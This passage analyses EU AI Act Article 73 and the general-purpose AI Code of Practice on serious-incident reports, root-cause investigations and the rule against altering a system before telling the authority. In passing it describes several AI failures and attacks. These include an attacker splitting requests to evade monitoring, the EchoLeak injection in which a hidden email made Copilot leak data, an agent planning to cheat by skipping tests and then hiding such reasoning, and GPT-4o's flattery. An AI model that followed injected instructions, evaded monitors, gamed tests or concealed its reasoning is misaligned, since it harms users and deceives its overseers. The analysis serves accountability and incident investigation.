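The provider marks each report as initial, follow-up, final, or combined initial and final. In an initial or follow-up report, it also gives the date on which it expects to send the next one. This partly makes up for the missing deadline, because the authority has a good reason to ask why a provider missed a date it set itself. However, the form does not prevent the provider from naming a new date each time.

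A final report can also conclude that the incident was not reportable, as long as the provider gives its reasons. For example, a provider might report damage to a substation as possibly irreversible, then learn a week later that engineers can repair it cheaply. It can close the file with such a report, which makes cautious early reporting less burdensome.

The form fits Article 73 poorly in places. It has no box for a widespread infringement, which has its own two-day limit. It does have a box for "all other reportable incidents", although the Act's definition of a serious incident is a closed list. The form also asks how many users the incident affected. The users of a recruitment tool are employers, so a provider whose tool rejected 5,000 women would have to give that number in the free-text description. The Commission asked for suggestions on the form in its *Targeted stakeholder consultation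 on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, so a final version may correct these points.

The form also has fields for the date the provider detected the incident and the date it became aware that the incident was reportable. An authority can compare the two to see how long the provider took to recognise its duty to report.

The form ends with a disclaimer that submitting it does not mean the provider or the authority has concluded that the content is complete or accurate, or that the system caused or contributed to the incident. Just below, the provider affirms that the information is correct to the best of its knowledge. The two statements are compatible because a provider can report honestly on the second day and still be wrong about the cause.

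### The nine items in the Code

The Code is more specific about contents. In Measure 9.2, Samwald and colleagues list the minimum information that a Signatory must track, document and report to the AI Office and, as applicable, to national authorities:

1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximation;
2. the harm, and the victim or affected group;
3. the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to the incident;
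4. the model involved;
5. a description of the available material that shows the model's involvement;
6. what, if anything, the Signatory has done or intends to do in response;
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, which describes the model's outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failure or circumvention of safeguards;
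9. any patterns from monitoring after release that may reasonably be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

Items 1 to 7 belong in the initial report. Items 8 and 9 may come later, because they usually take longer to establish. The chain of events in item 3 might be that an attacker asked a model for code, received it and used it to enter a company's network. In the root cause analysis, the Signatory has to explain why the model produced the code despite its safeguards. For item 9, the Signatory may have to search months of records for failed attempts.

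Under Measure 9.3, however, each intermediate report must update the initial report and add further information "as available", so a Signatory cannot save items 8 and 9 for the final report. If the engineers find the root cause in the third week, it belongs in the next intermediate report.

Measure 9.2 lists near misses only as background to a serious incident, so it does not require a report on a near miss alone.

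If a Signatory does not yet have some of the information, it must say so in its report rather than leave the field blank. Otherwise, the AI Office could not tell whether the Signatory had no answer or had overlooked the question. The level of detail depends on the severity of the incident, and the Signatory may redact information that other EU law requires it to protect.

An incomplete report must still be accurate. In September 2026, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used a German wiki to exchange messages. According to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026), he added that the Act requires such reports to describe a company's proposed measures accurately. On that view, a Signatory that has only discussed a new safeguard should describe it under item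 6 as a plan, and correct the entry in the next update if the plan changes.

### When an incident is resolved

The 60-day deadline for the final report runs from the date the incident is resolved. The Code's glossary (Samwald et al.) defines an incident as resolved once the Signatory has taken corrective steps that repair the harm, where possible, and that evaluate and reduce the related systemic risks.

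This gives the Signatory considerable control over the date. The AI Office does not have to agree that the incident is resolved, and the Signatory must adopt measures but does not have to prove that they work. If the harm is irreversible, as with a death, only the measures against future risk matter, so even a fatal incident could count as resolved within days.

The definition also does not expressly require the Signatory to have found the cause. Although it is hard to mitigate a risk without some idea of where it came from, a company can shut down a feature first and work out later why it failed. In that case, it has the 60 days to finish the root cause analysis.

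A Signatory could misuse the definition by declaring an incident resolved too early, which ends the updates due every four weeks but sets a fixed date for the root cause analysis. It could also keep the incident open, in which case it must continue the updates but has no date by which it must complete the analysis. A company that does not want to explain its own mistakes may find the second option more tempting, because an update with little new in it takes almost no effort to write.

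The Code offers some protection against both. Signatories must interpret it in light of its purpose, which a purely formal measure would not serve. The AI Office can also ask a Signatory why an incident is still open or why it is closed, but the Office would have to know enough about the incident to recognise the problem.

The final report could instead have been due a fixed period after the initial report, as under many reporting laws. That deadline would be easier to enforce, but it could force a company to state a cause before it had found one. Tying the final report to the remedy also has a precedent. The Brussels Times notes that under the Cyber Resilience Act, the final report on an actively exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available. However, customers can usually see that a software fix has been released, but they often can't see a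 change to a model's safeguards.

The final report must cover all nine items, but Measure 9.2 requires them only to the best of the Signatory's knowledge. If the Signatory still does not know the cause when the 60 days end, stating this and describing what the engineers ruled out should therefore be enough to satisfy the Code. The Code has no rule for reopening an incident if the corrective measures fail. In that case, the Signatory should resume its updates, because the incident is effectively unresolved.

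### A breach in January 2028

Suppose that on Friday 14 January 2028 a Signatory learns that an outsider has used its model to break into a logistics company's servers and copy source code from them. This is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the initial report is due five days later. The investigation might then go as follows.

| Report | Due by | What the Signatory knows | What it records as unknown |
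|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 19 January | The attack began around 9 January. Logs connect the model to it through one customer account, which the Signatory has closed. | When the attack ended, how much code the attacker copied, the root cause, and whether there were earlier attempts |
| First intermediate | 16 February | The attack ended on 14 January. The attacker split the task into requests that looked harmless. | Why the monitoring did not connect the requests, and whether there were earlier attempts |
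| Second intermediate | 15 March | A software update in December had weakened the monitoring. Two similar attempts had failed in the autumn. | Whether a repaired monitoring system would stop other attackers |
| Final | 31 May | All nine items, including the root cause and the two near misses | Anything the Signatory could not establish |

On 1 April, the Signatory adopts a repaired monitoring system and completes its assessment of the remaining risk, so the incident is resolved. It no longer has to send the update due on 12 April, and its final report is due by 31 May, 60 days after the resolution.

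The AI Office could therefore hear nothing from the Signatory for eleven weeks, from 15 March to 31 May. The Code does not require the Signatory to say that it considers an incident resolved, so when no report arrives on 12 April, the AI Office cannot tell whether the Signatory has resolved the incident or missed an update. The Signatory could prevent this confusion by sending a short message on 1 April to say that it considers the incident resolved.

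The dates of the updates also depend on when the Signatory files its first report. If it reports on 17 January, two days early, the first update is due on 14 February. Sending an update early probably makes the next one due earlier too, because "at least every four weeks" suggests that no gap should be longer than four weeks. On this reading, a Signatory that sends an update on 1 February owes the next one by 29 February.

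### The form for general-purpose models

According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, the Commission published its form for models with systemic risk on 4 November 2025. Providers can use the form to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), and its fields match the information that Commitment 9 requires.

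In the first fields, the provider gives the dates of the incident, which may be approximate, the harm and the people it affected, the chain of events, and the model. The provider then describes the evidence of the model's involvement, but does not have to attach all of it. Under the Code, the provider reports what, "if anything", it intends to do in response or recommends to the authorities, so those fields may contain "none". The last fields are for the root cause analysis and the patterns from monitoring. In an initial report, the provider can write there that the information is not yet available.

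According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission said that the form would promote consistent and transparent reporting. It probably will for a single report, but it is less suitable for a series because it lacks a clear field that identifies a report as initial, intermediate or final, which act legal says one would expect. An official who opens the March report in the example above may therefore have to compare it with earlier reports to see what has changed and what is still missing.

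The Code sets a detailed timetable for reports, but the form that goes with it has no box for the type of report. The Commission's earlier draft form for high-risk systems has boxes for this and a field for the expected date of the next report, although Article 73 does not provide for intermediate reports. A provider reporting under the Code can make up for the missing box by writing at the top the type of report, the date of the previous one and the date of any resolution.

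The Commission also states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which matches recital (j) of the Code. act legal compares this to the EU's data protection law, under which notifying a data breach does not automatically lead to sanctions, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. The statement covers only the act of reporting, and does not rule out action by the AI Office over a breach of the Act that the report reveals. For example, a company that describes a weakened monitoring system under item 8 has still supplied evidence about its safeguards.

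### Similar incidents and old records

The Code lets a Signatory report similar incidents together if they occur "within the reporting timelines", but it is unclear how long that period is. It could be the two to fifteen days before the initial report is due. It could also run until the final report, because the rule is in Measure 9.3, which is titled "Reporting timelines" and covers the updates and the final report as well. On that reading, a Signatory could first mention a second, similar break-in on 20 February in its update of 15 March, more than three weeks later.

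The narrower reading is better, because the wider one would let a Signatory avoid the five-day limit whenever it already had a similar incident open. Grouping also complicates final reports. If the Signatory resolves the first incident in April and the second in July, the final report on the first is still due by June, and updates on the second should continue.

On the high-risk form, the box for a "combined initial and final" report is for a provider that already has the whole explanation when it first reports. The box is unrelated to grouping.

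Under Measure 9.4, a Signatory must keep its documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the date of the incident, whichever is later. In the example, it must keep the final report of 31 May 2028 until at least 31 May 2033. It must keep monitoring records from autumn 2027 for at least five years from the incident in January 2028.

This period helps only if the records exist. Samwald and colleagues warn in recital (j) that relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a Signatory becomes aware of an incident, and conclude that companies need to track it beforehand. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether companies do. In a late 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, found no information about frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind,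 Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal incident response plans, including some specific to AI safety, so companies may have procedures that they do not publish.

Article 73 sets no retention period for incident records. Article 19 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, a short minimum given that the complete report has no deadline. A provider that has filed an initial report should suspend automatic deletion of any logs it may need.

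### Early reports or fuller ones

An early report lets an authority act while the harm may still be spreading. In the January 2028 example, the AI Office learns of the attack 19 weeks before the final report is due. If the Signatory had waited until it understood why its monitoring failed, the AI Office would not have heard about the attack until about March, and other developers might have been vulnerable to the same technique in the meantime.

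Early reports also have drawbacks. The first explanation may be wrong, and an authority that relies on it may demand the wrong remedy. Handling many reports with little detail also takes up staff time. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* limits the reporting duty to serious incidents, partly to keep authorities from receiving information that needs no action.

There is little experience with AI incident reporting to judge this trade-off by, but other industries have reported accidents for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine safety-critical industries in the United States, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. It distinguishes between systems that help an industry learn from incidents and systems that hold companies accountable for them. Few systems do both, because the goals often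 require opposite designs. People share their mistakes more freely with a recipient who cannot punish them.

The EU rules use the same reports for both goals. The draft guidance lists accountability as well as early warning among the aims of Article 73. Under the Code, a Signatory investigates an incident to improve its assessment of systemic risk, then sends the results to the body that enforces the Act. The problem Wei and Heim describe may mainly affect voluntary systems, where a company that fears a fine can stay silent. The AI Act requires providers to report, but a legal duty is better at ensuring that a report arrives than that it is frank.

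This risk is greater in the later reports. In the first week, a provider has good reasons to leave gaps, and the dates, the victim and the model are already useful to the authority. A vague root cause analysis four months later is a bigger loss, because other companies and the authorities could learn the most from that analysis. It also requires the company to describe its own failures, so its lawyers will want to remove detail.

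Wei and Heim suggest that regulators who want both learning and accountability could create a separate system for each. Developers already have something like a learning system among themselves. The Future of Life Institute describes an agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but found the details of its use unclear. Under such an agreement, companies could warn each other quickly without fear of a fine. However, the AI Office would not receive the information through it, and it covers only the companies that signed.

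The research also suggests that updates are valuable because different sources can hold different information about the same incident. In the US database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff submitted 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that duplicated reports from other sources. Knowledge of an AI incident can be divided in the same way. A model's developer has the logs, but the victim knows what the attacker took, so the developer may be unable to complete even item 2 until the victim replies.

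These comparisons have limits. Wei and Heim leave out security incidents in which outsiders compromise the AI system itself, so their findings apply less to stolen model weights than to harmful outputs. They also consider the investigation of AI incidents immature, which is a reason to give companies time to find a cause, but a weaker reason to leave the complete report under Article 73 without a deadline. National authorities could largely make up for the missing deadline without a change in the law, by holding each provider to the date it enters on the form and asking for a written explanation if it misses that date.

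## Investigating the cause after the report

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 73(6) requires a provider that has reported a serious incident to perform "the necessary investigations" without delay, including a risk assessment of the incident and corrective action. Signatories to the Code make a similar commitment for their models in Measure 9.2. Neither text explains how to investigate, and even the company that built an AI system can struggle to establish why the system produced a particular output.

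### The duty to investigate, correct and cooperate

Article 73(6) places the investigation after the report, but a provider needs some evidence earlier to judge whether a causal link between its system and the incident is at least reasonably likely, which is the threshold for most reports. After reporting, it has to find out why its system was involved.

The Act does not define a risk assessment of the incident, but the assessment presumably covers how serious the harm was, who else is exposed to the same fault and how likely the fault is to recur. Corrective action could be a repair, a warning to deployers or a withdrawal. Some repairs destroy evidence, so Article 73(6) also restricts changes to the system before the provider has informed the authorities.

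Under the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a deployer that cannot reach the provider takes on the provider's obligations, with the necessary adaptations. A hospital in that position can save its records and stop using the system, but it cannot examine the training data, so its "necessary" investigation is probably much smaller than the provider's.

The provider must also cooperate with the authorities during the investigation. According to the draft, this includes complying with the measures they order and replying within a reasonable time, at most 24 hours. The Commission does not explain whether a reply must answer the question in full. A provider can confirm a software version in a day, but it may need weeks to work out how the system treated applicants over the past year. A sensible provider would reply within 24 hours with what it knows and say when it will send the rest.

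The provider must also cooperate, where relevant, with the notified body, the independent organisation that assessed the product before sale. The sentence in the draft that should explain when this is relevant is unfinished. The question arises mainly for Annex I products such as lifts, because providers of most Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, assess their own compliance and have no notified body.

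In Measure 9.2, Samwald and colleagues ask Signatories to investigate the causes and effects of an incident "with a view to informing systemic risk assessment". The maker of a recruitment tool investigates mainly to correct that tool, whereas a Signatory also has to consider whether its model is more dangerous than it had assumed. If an incident probably indicates that a model's risks are unacceptable, Measure 1.3 requires the Signatory to reassess its Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how it manages such risks. Measure 9.2 does not require corrective action, but Measure 1.2 commits Signatories to mitigate systemic risks, which includes "addressing serious incidents as appropriate". Signatories also commit to providing resources in proportion to the severity of the incident and their model's part in it.

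### What the rules leave open

Neither Article 73(6) nor Measure 9.2 sets a standard of proof, so a provider does not know how sure it must be before it names a cause. Neither prescribes a method or a deadline for finishing the investigation, and both let the provider investigate itself.

Writing about the third draft of the Code, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) observed in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the EU had not described how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information to base it on. The final version is more specific about what the analysis must describe but still contains no method.

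There are good reasons why the AI Act doesn't prescribe a method of investigation. A lift controller and a credit-scoring system need different tests, and a method written into law in 2024 might already be out of date. But one provider can interview two engineers while another runs thousands of tests, and both can claim to have done what was necessary. An authority that finds an investigation too shallow has to argue that a particular missing test was needed.

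Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the Commission's approach requires little causal information at first. They warn that open-ended questions on the reporting forms, with little guidance, may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows.

The Code sets a demanding standard for a related task, model evaluation. Under its glossary, rigorous evaluations may involve large samples, repeated runs under different conditions and controls for confounding variables (other factors that could explain a result). Other researchers should also be able to reproduce the evaluations. The standard was not written for incident investigations, but a Signatory that replays an incident is doing much the same work and would find it hard to justify a much lower standard.

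### From the records to a cause

Ezell and colleagues offer one of the more detailed frameworks for this work. They designed it for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as browsers and email accounts, but much of it applies to other AI systems. It draws on methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, in which investigators trace an accident from a person's mistake back to working conditions, supervision and company policy. The framework sorts possible causes into three groups:

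- **System factors** come from development: the training data, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its users and tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular use, such as a vague task, a faulty tool or a web page with misleading content.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice information, understand it, choose a course of action or carry it out. The term describes behaviour and does not imply that the system has a human-like mind.

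The investigator begins by reconstructing the sequence of events. This requires timestamped logs from each component, because a record of the model's final answer does not show whether a filter failed before or after the model produced it. The sequence should also include complaints. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend keeping organisational records, such as records of who approved a change and which risks the company had accepted, because a management decision may have contributed to the failure.

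Next, the investigator identifies the exact version and configuration, not just the model's name. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations after a change to its system prompt. An investigator who tested the same model with the old prompt would have found nothing wrong. A log of changes to the model, the prompt and the scaffolding helps narrow the search.

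The investigator can then replay the original inputs on a copy of the system. The first replay should use the same settings and start with the tools in the same state as in the incident. If it does not reproduce the failure, either the output varies by chance or the reconstruction is incomplete.

Once the investigator can reproduce the failure, they change one factor at a time. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed in 2025, could be investigated this way. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. An investigator with a copy of the system could remove the email and see whether the leak stopped, then restore the email and add a filter for hidden instructions. If each change stopped the leak on its own, the email and the missing filter would both be causes, in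 the sense that the leak depended on both.

The last step is to separate the trigger from the conditions that let it do harm. In EchoLeak, the trigger was the email, and the conditions included the assistant's access to the inbox and the failure of its scaffolding to catch either the malicious input or the harmful output. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning and the documentation of Microsoft's defences to find out, and to judge whether the repair was adequate.

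Separating the conditions that led to an incident matters because different people can correct them. For example, a developer can improve a filter, but only the deployer can require an employee to check the output. Sidhu and colleagues describe a reporting framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that distinguishes a direct cause from a contributing factor and has categories for overreliance, intentional misuse and human error.

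Earlier incidents can suggest which factors to test. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that general incident databases rarely record how a failure came about. Its catalogue has 487 records of events involving AI agents, with labels for the agent's causal role, the mechanism and any missing information. Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm, but Kumar and colleagues caution that this share reflects which events they collected and does not measure risk. Investigators can use the registry to see what caused earlier failures, but not to estimate how likely the same cause is in a new case.

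### An invented example: a recruitment filter

In an invented example, 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs. An AI filter shortlists 30% of the men and 18% of the women, and the employer reads only the shortlisted applications. The provider neutralises gendered wording in all 1,000 applications, so that "captain of the women's rowing team" becomes "captain of the rowing team", and reruns them on a copy of the system.

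| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 500 (18%) | 12 percentage points |
| Replay with neutral wording | 145 of 500 (29%) | 140 of 500 (28%) | 1 percentage point |

Chance is a poor explanation for the original gap. If the filter were equally likely to shortlist men and women, a gap this large would appear in roughly one in 100,000 pools of this size. That alone does not prove that the filter responded to gender, because the men might have been better qualified. The replay addresses this objection because both runs include the same people with the same qualifications, and only the wording differs.

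The draft guidance uses a but-for test, under which a malfunction is causal if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it. If the malfunction is the filter's response to gendered wording, the replay is strong evidence that it caused most of the gap. At least 50 women made the shortlist only when the wording was neutral. The number may be higher because, for example, 60 women could have gained a place while 10 lost theirs. To find out which women lost a place because of the wording, the provider has to compare the two results for each applicant.

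The provider should also check that the editing itself did not raise the scores. It could replace other words in the same applications with neutral synonyms and run them again. If the women's rate stays near 18%, the gendered wording is the likely cause. If it rises, the filter may instead be sensitive to small changes in the text.

The replay does not show why the filter responded to the wording. The filter may have learned the pattern from past hiring decisions, or the employer may have set it to favour applicants who resemble current staff. These causes have different remedies, and the provider would need to test a version with different training data or settings to tell them apart.

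The result also does not prove that any of the 50 women would have been hired. They lost the chance to have a person read their application, which may be enough for an infringement of equal-treatment law, but missing out on a job is a further harm that needs its own evidence. The replay shortlists 285 people instead of 240. If the employer had room for only 240, some of the women would have displaced other applicants, and the provider would have to repeat the replay with that limit.

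The but-for test can also miss a cause. Suppose the filter marks applicants down for gendered wording and for a career break, and either alone is enough for rejection. If a woman's application contains both, the filter will still reject her when the provider neutralises only the wording or removes only the career break, which would suggest that neither mattered. The provider has to change both together to see that the filter's faults kept her off the shortlist.

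The remaining one-point gap does not show that the repaired filter is fair either. With groups of this size, it could easily be chance, but the figures are also compatible with a real gap of as much as six points. Equal rates also would not show that the filter picks the best candidates or treats people of different ethnic origins alike.

The employer's decision to read only the shortlist contributed to the harm, because a recruiter who had looked at the rejected applications might have noticed the pattern. But the provider cannot blame the employer for this. The draft excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors, and relying on a filter to reduce the number of applications is the product's intended use. The draft gives a recruitment system used in this way as an example of indirect causation.

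The provider's risk assessment has to cover more than the one employer. If the same version of the filter screened 100,000 women elsewhere with the same effect, about 10,000 of them missed a shortlist. Corrective action would therefore include repairing the filter, warning the other employers and screening the rejected applicants again.

### Why the cause can remain uncertain

Many AI systems choose each word partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs and a single replay proves little. If a failure occurs in 20% of runs, an investigator needs 14 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it occurs in 1% of runs, they need 299. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the random seed and the temperature, the settings that control this variation, so that others can reproduce the original run more closely.

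When a system's outputs are random, the but-for test gives a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose a medical assistant recommends a dangerous dose in 20% of replays with a certain document in its context, and in 5% without it. If the document never prevents the error, it accounts for 15 of every 20 errors, so there is a 75% chance that it caused the error that harmed a patient. If the rate without the document were 15%, that chance would fall to 25%, even though the document would still raise the error rate.

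The missing standard of proof matters here. For the causal link that makes an incident reportable, the draft uses both "reasonably likely" and "more probable", and the document in the second case might meet one but not the other. A provider should avoid this problem by reporting the rates themselves. It should also correct a factor that raises the risk, even if that factor probably didn't cause this injury.

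Causes are harder to identify when they act in combination. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company later wrote that changes that had looked beneficial individually may have contributed to the problem when combined. Testing every combination of ten such changes would require 1,024 versions of the system, not counting repeat runs, and if the changes were to training, each version would require a new model. An investigator has to choose the most likely combinations to test and state which ones remain untested.

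A provider that builds on another company's model may not be able to run these tests. The model's developer might have replaced the version since the incident, or might not let customers fix the random seed. Article 25(4) of the Act will help once it applies, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. That agreement should cover access to old model versions and logs after an incident, since the provider will have little bargaining power by then.

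Some evidence will be gone before anyone looks for it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept its models' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers agreements to store no data by default. These arrangements protect users' privacy, but if a victim complains six weeks after an incident, the prompt that explains it may no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents perform riskier tasks, such as making financial decisions, even if nobody has reported an incident.

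Other evidence may never have been in the provider's logs. A browser agent's records may be screenshots, which do not show what the user agreed to in an earlier session. When several agents work together, their memory systems may not keep enough information for an investigator to trace an error from one agent to another.

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this text can help investigators find the cause of an incident. In one evaluation that Ezell and colleagues describe, an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained its plan to cheat by skipping software tests. But the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, and researchers found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour.

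Investigators should treat an AI system's stated reasoning as a hypothesis to test. For example, a recruitment filter might reject a woman because she "lacks leadership experience". If she makes the shortlist once the provider replaces the gendered wording in her application with neutral wording and leaves her experience unchanged, the stated reason was at best incomplete. If instead adding a year of leadership experience changes the result and changing the wording does not, the stated reason is much more credible.

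### Outside investigators

A provider that investigates its own system may have to conclude that its negligence hurt somebody. It decides which tests to run, and it can stop once it has an explanation it finds acceptable. Ezell and colleagues add that developers may not use the best methods of causal analysis and have poor incentives to share what they find. They do not expect authorities to make up for these problems easily, because regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse AI incidents in depth.

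An outside investigator could check the provider's conclusion and combine evidence from the developer, the provider and the deployer when none of them wants to show its records to the others. In aviation, Regulation (EU) No 996/2010 already has serious accidents investigated by national authorities independent of airlines and manufacturers. The AI Act has no equivalent body, but the Code has a usable definition of independence. An "independent external" person has no financial, operational or management dependence on the Signatory and is free from its control in reaching conclusions.

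Companies can object that the evidence is confidential. Activity logs may contain users' private conversations, and a full replay may require access to the model's internal workings, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Redaction only partly solves this, because Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data.

Ezell and colleagues propose giving investigators controlled access to the model, either on the company's premises or through a special interface, without letting them take a copy away. The British and American government AI institutes set some precedent for this when they tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. But the public would have to trust an analysis it cannot check, so Ezell and colleagues also call for publishing part of the incident data or regular reports on trends.

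The objection that an outside investigation would be too slow is harder to answer. An outsider has to negotiate access and learn how the system works, while Article 73(6) requires the provider to act without delay. Aviation investigators aim to publish their final report within twelve months if possible, and a discriminatory recruitment filter should not stay in use for that long. But the provider can stop the harm before the cause is fully explained. It can suspend the filter and preserve the evidence on the first day, deliver its own findings within weeks, and let an outsider test them afterwards.

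That division leaves the provider in charge of the evidence during the first days, when it is easiest to lose. Developers of the most capable models could reduce this problem by choosing an investigator and agreeing on access before an incident. A standing arrangement would be disproportionate for a small company with one high-risk product, where an outside investigation makes sense only after a death or when many people are affected. Article 73(6) and the Code do not prevent a company from inviting outside investigators, and outside researchers did examine the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. But a company that expects embarrassing findings can choose not to invite anyone, even though such cases most need an outside investigation.

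## The rule against altering the system before telling the authority

An investigator can replay an incident only if the system, or an exact copy, is still as it was when the harm occurred. The provider controls the system and often has good reason to change it at once, because the fault may still be hurting people. Article 73(6) therefore requires the provider to tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission's draft guidance extends this duty to almost any change that could hamper the authorities' work, including an emergency repair.

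### What Article 73(6) requires

In the European Commission's consolidated text, the rule covers "any investigation which involves altering the AI system concerned" if the alteration "may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes". The wording closely follows the EU's medical device rules, where taking a faulty device apart can destroy the only evidence. Software is easier to preserve because a provider can experiment on a copy.

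The provider has to inform the authorities but does not need their permission. Article 73(6) sets no waiting period and does not require the authority to reply, so a provider that sends an email at 22:14 may start altering the system at 22:15. An authority that objects would have to order the provider to stop, and by then a quick change would be complete. The authority mainly gains a warning and a record of what changed.

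The rule does not expressly require the provider to preserve anything either. A provider could tell the authority that it was about to overwrite the faulty version and then do so without breaking this rule. It would probably breach its duties to investigate and cooperate, which are in the same paragraph.

The provider must notify the authority of the alteration itself ("such action"), so a report that only describes the incident is not enough. The provider can report the incident and the planned alteration in one message, because the Commission's draft form for high-risk systems has fields for remedial action and planned investigations. If the incident occurred in several Member States, the provider should inform each authority that receives a report.

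Providers can carry out many investigations without first informing the authority. Reading logs or replaying inputs on a copy does not alter the system, and changing the user interface's colour scheme will rarely affect an evaluation of the cause. But the threshold is low, since "may affect" requires only a possibility. "Any subsequent evaluation" is also broad enough to include evaluations by an outside investigator or a court's expert, as well as the authority's own.

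The rule probably applies even before the provider has reported the incident. Article 73(6) begins with investigations that follow the report, but the sentence on alterations refers to "any investigation". If the rule applied only after the report, a provider that learned of an injury on the first day could rewrite the system on the second and report on the fifteenth. But the rule has no effect until the provider knows of an incident, and a routine weekly update may replace the faulty version before anybody complains. Providers can guard against this only by routinely keeping old versions.

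The rule names only the provider, so it largely does not cover deployers. An employer that changes the settings of a recruitment tool after a complaint may destroy evidence without breaching the rule. The provider can address this in its contract or instructions for use.

### The Commission's wider reading

In the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, the Commission requires notice of "any change" that could negatively affect the assessment or other measures under Article 19 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. That article concerns products that present a serious risk, which authorities can have withdrawn or recalled. (The draft gives the regulation's number as 2019/1029, a misprint for 2019/1020 that the consultation questionnaire repeats.)

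The Commission's draft is broader than the Act because it drops the word "investigation" and protects the authorities' assessment of the risk as well as the search for causes. But it is narrower in covering only changes with a negative effect, so a provider that switches on more detailed logging during its investigation would not need to give notice, although a very literal reading of the Act might require it.

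The draft lists factors for deciding whether a provider has altered the system:

- changes to components directly involved in the incident, including software updates, hardware replacements and configuration changes;
- changes that affect the availability of data for the technical investigation, such as overwriting training datasets or disabling monitoring tools;
- changes that affect the ability to reconstruct the sequence of events, such as modifying log files, sensor data or decision-making algorithms.

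A fourth entry is only a placeholder, and the Commission asked respondents to suggest further factors.

The Act's wording gives good reasons to doubt this reading. A company that patches a system to stop it from injuring people is repairing it, and most people would not call that an investigation. The Commission cannot add to the Act through guidance. Some of the Commission's examples also stretch the phrase "altering the AI system". A company usually stores training data separately from the finished system, so overwriting the data destroys evidence but does not alter the system.

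However, the wording of Article 73(6) does give the Commission some support. After requiring the provider to perform the necessary investigations, it states: "This shall include a risk assessment of the incident, and corrective action." Grammatically, corrective action is part of the investigation, so the rule against investigations that alter the system also covers repairs that alter it. The rule's purpose supports the same reading, because a patch removes the same evidence whether an engineer installs it to test a theory or to stop the harm. If repairs were exempt, a provider could avoid the rule by calling every experiment a repair.

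The Commission's reading is therefore persuasive for repairs to the system but much weaker for datasets and logs kept elsewhere. A provider that destroys such data or logs more clearly breaches its duties to investigate, cooperate and keep logs.

It is safer for a provider to give notice, which takes a few minutes, even if it has saved a copy of the system that it believes is complete. The provider alone decides whether the copy is complete, and it may discover a missing component only when the authority asks for it. A provider with a complete copy could still argue that it needs to give no notice, because changes to the live system cannot affect an evaluation that uses the copy. This argument fits the wording of the Act, and the draft leaves room for it by listing factors to consider rather than automatic triggers. The law firm Freshfields summarises these factors as changes that could make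 later analysis unreliable, which a change would not do if the copy were perfect.

Banks and investors objected to the wider reading. In its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) points out that incident response generally involves software updates, hardware replacements or configuration changes, the same changes the Commission lists as alterations. AFME wants the rule to cover only action that "may significantly affect" an investigation, so that the rule does not hamper incident response.

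AFME overstates the problem when it describes such action as prohibited, because the provider may go ahead once it has given notice. The Act also does not use the word "significantly", and a provider that does not yet know the cause cannot easily judge which changes are significant. But AFME is right that a separate notice for each change would be a burden, since a team may adjust a failing system thirty times in one night. The Act prescribes no form for the notice, so the provider could describe the planned changes in one message and keep a timed list of the changes it makes.

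Too many notices would also be a problem for the authorities. BSA, the software industry's trade association, warned in *EU* (2025) that incident reports on every minor fault would make the reporting system noisy and less able to spot serious incidents. Notices of changes could have the same effect, but the risk is smaller because the rule applies only once there is a serious incident to investigate.

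The Commission said in its consultation questionnaire that the AI Office would publish a summary of the responses. The AI Office does not appear to have done so, and it is unclear whether the Commission will accept AFME's proposal.

### Stopping the harm

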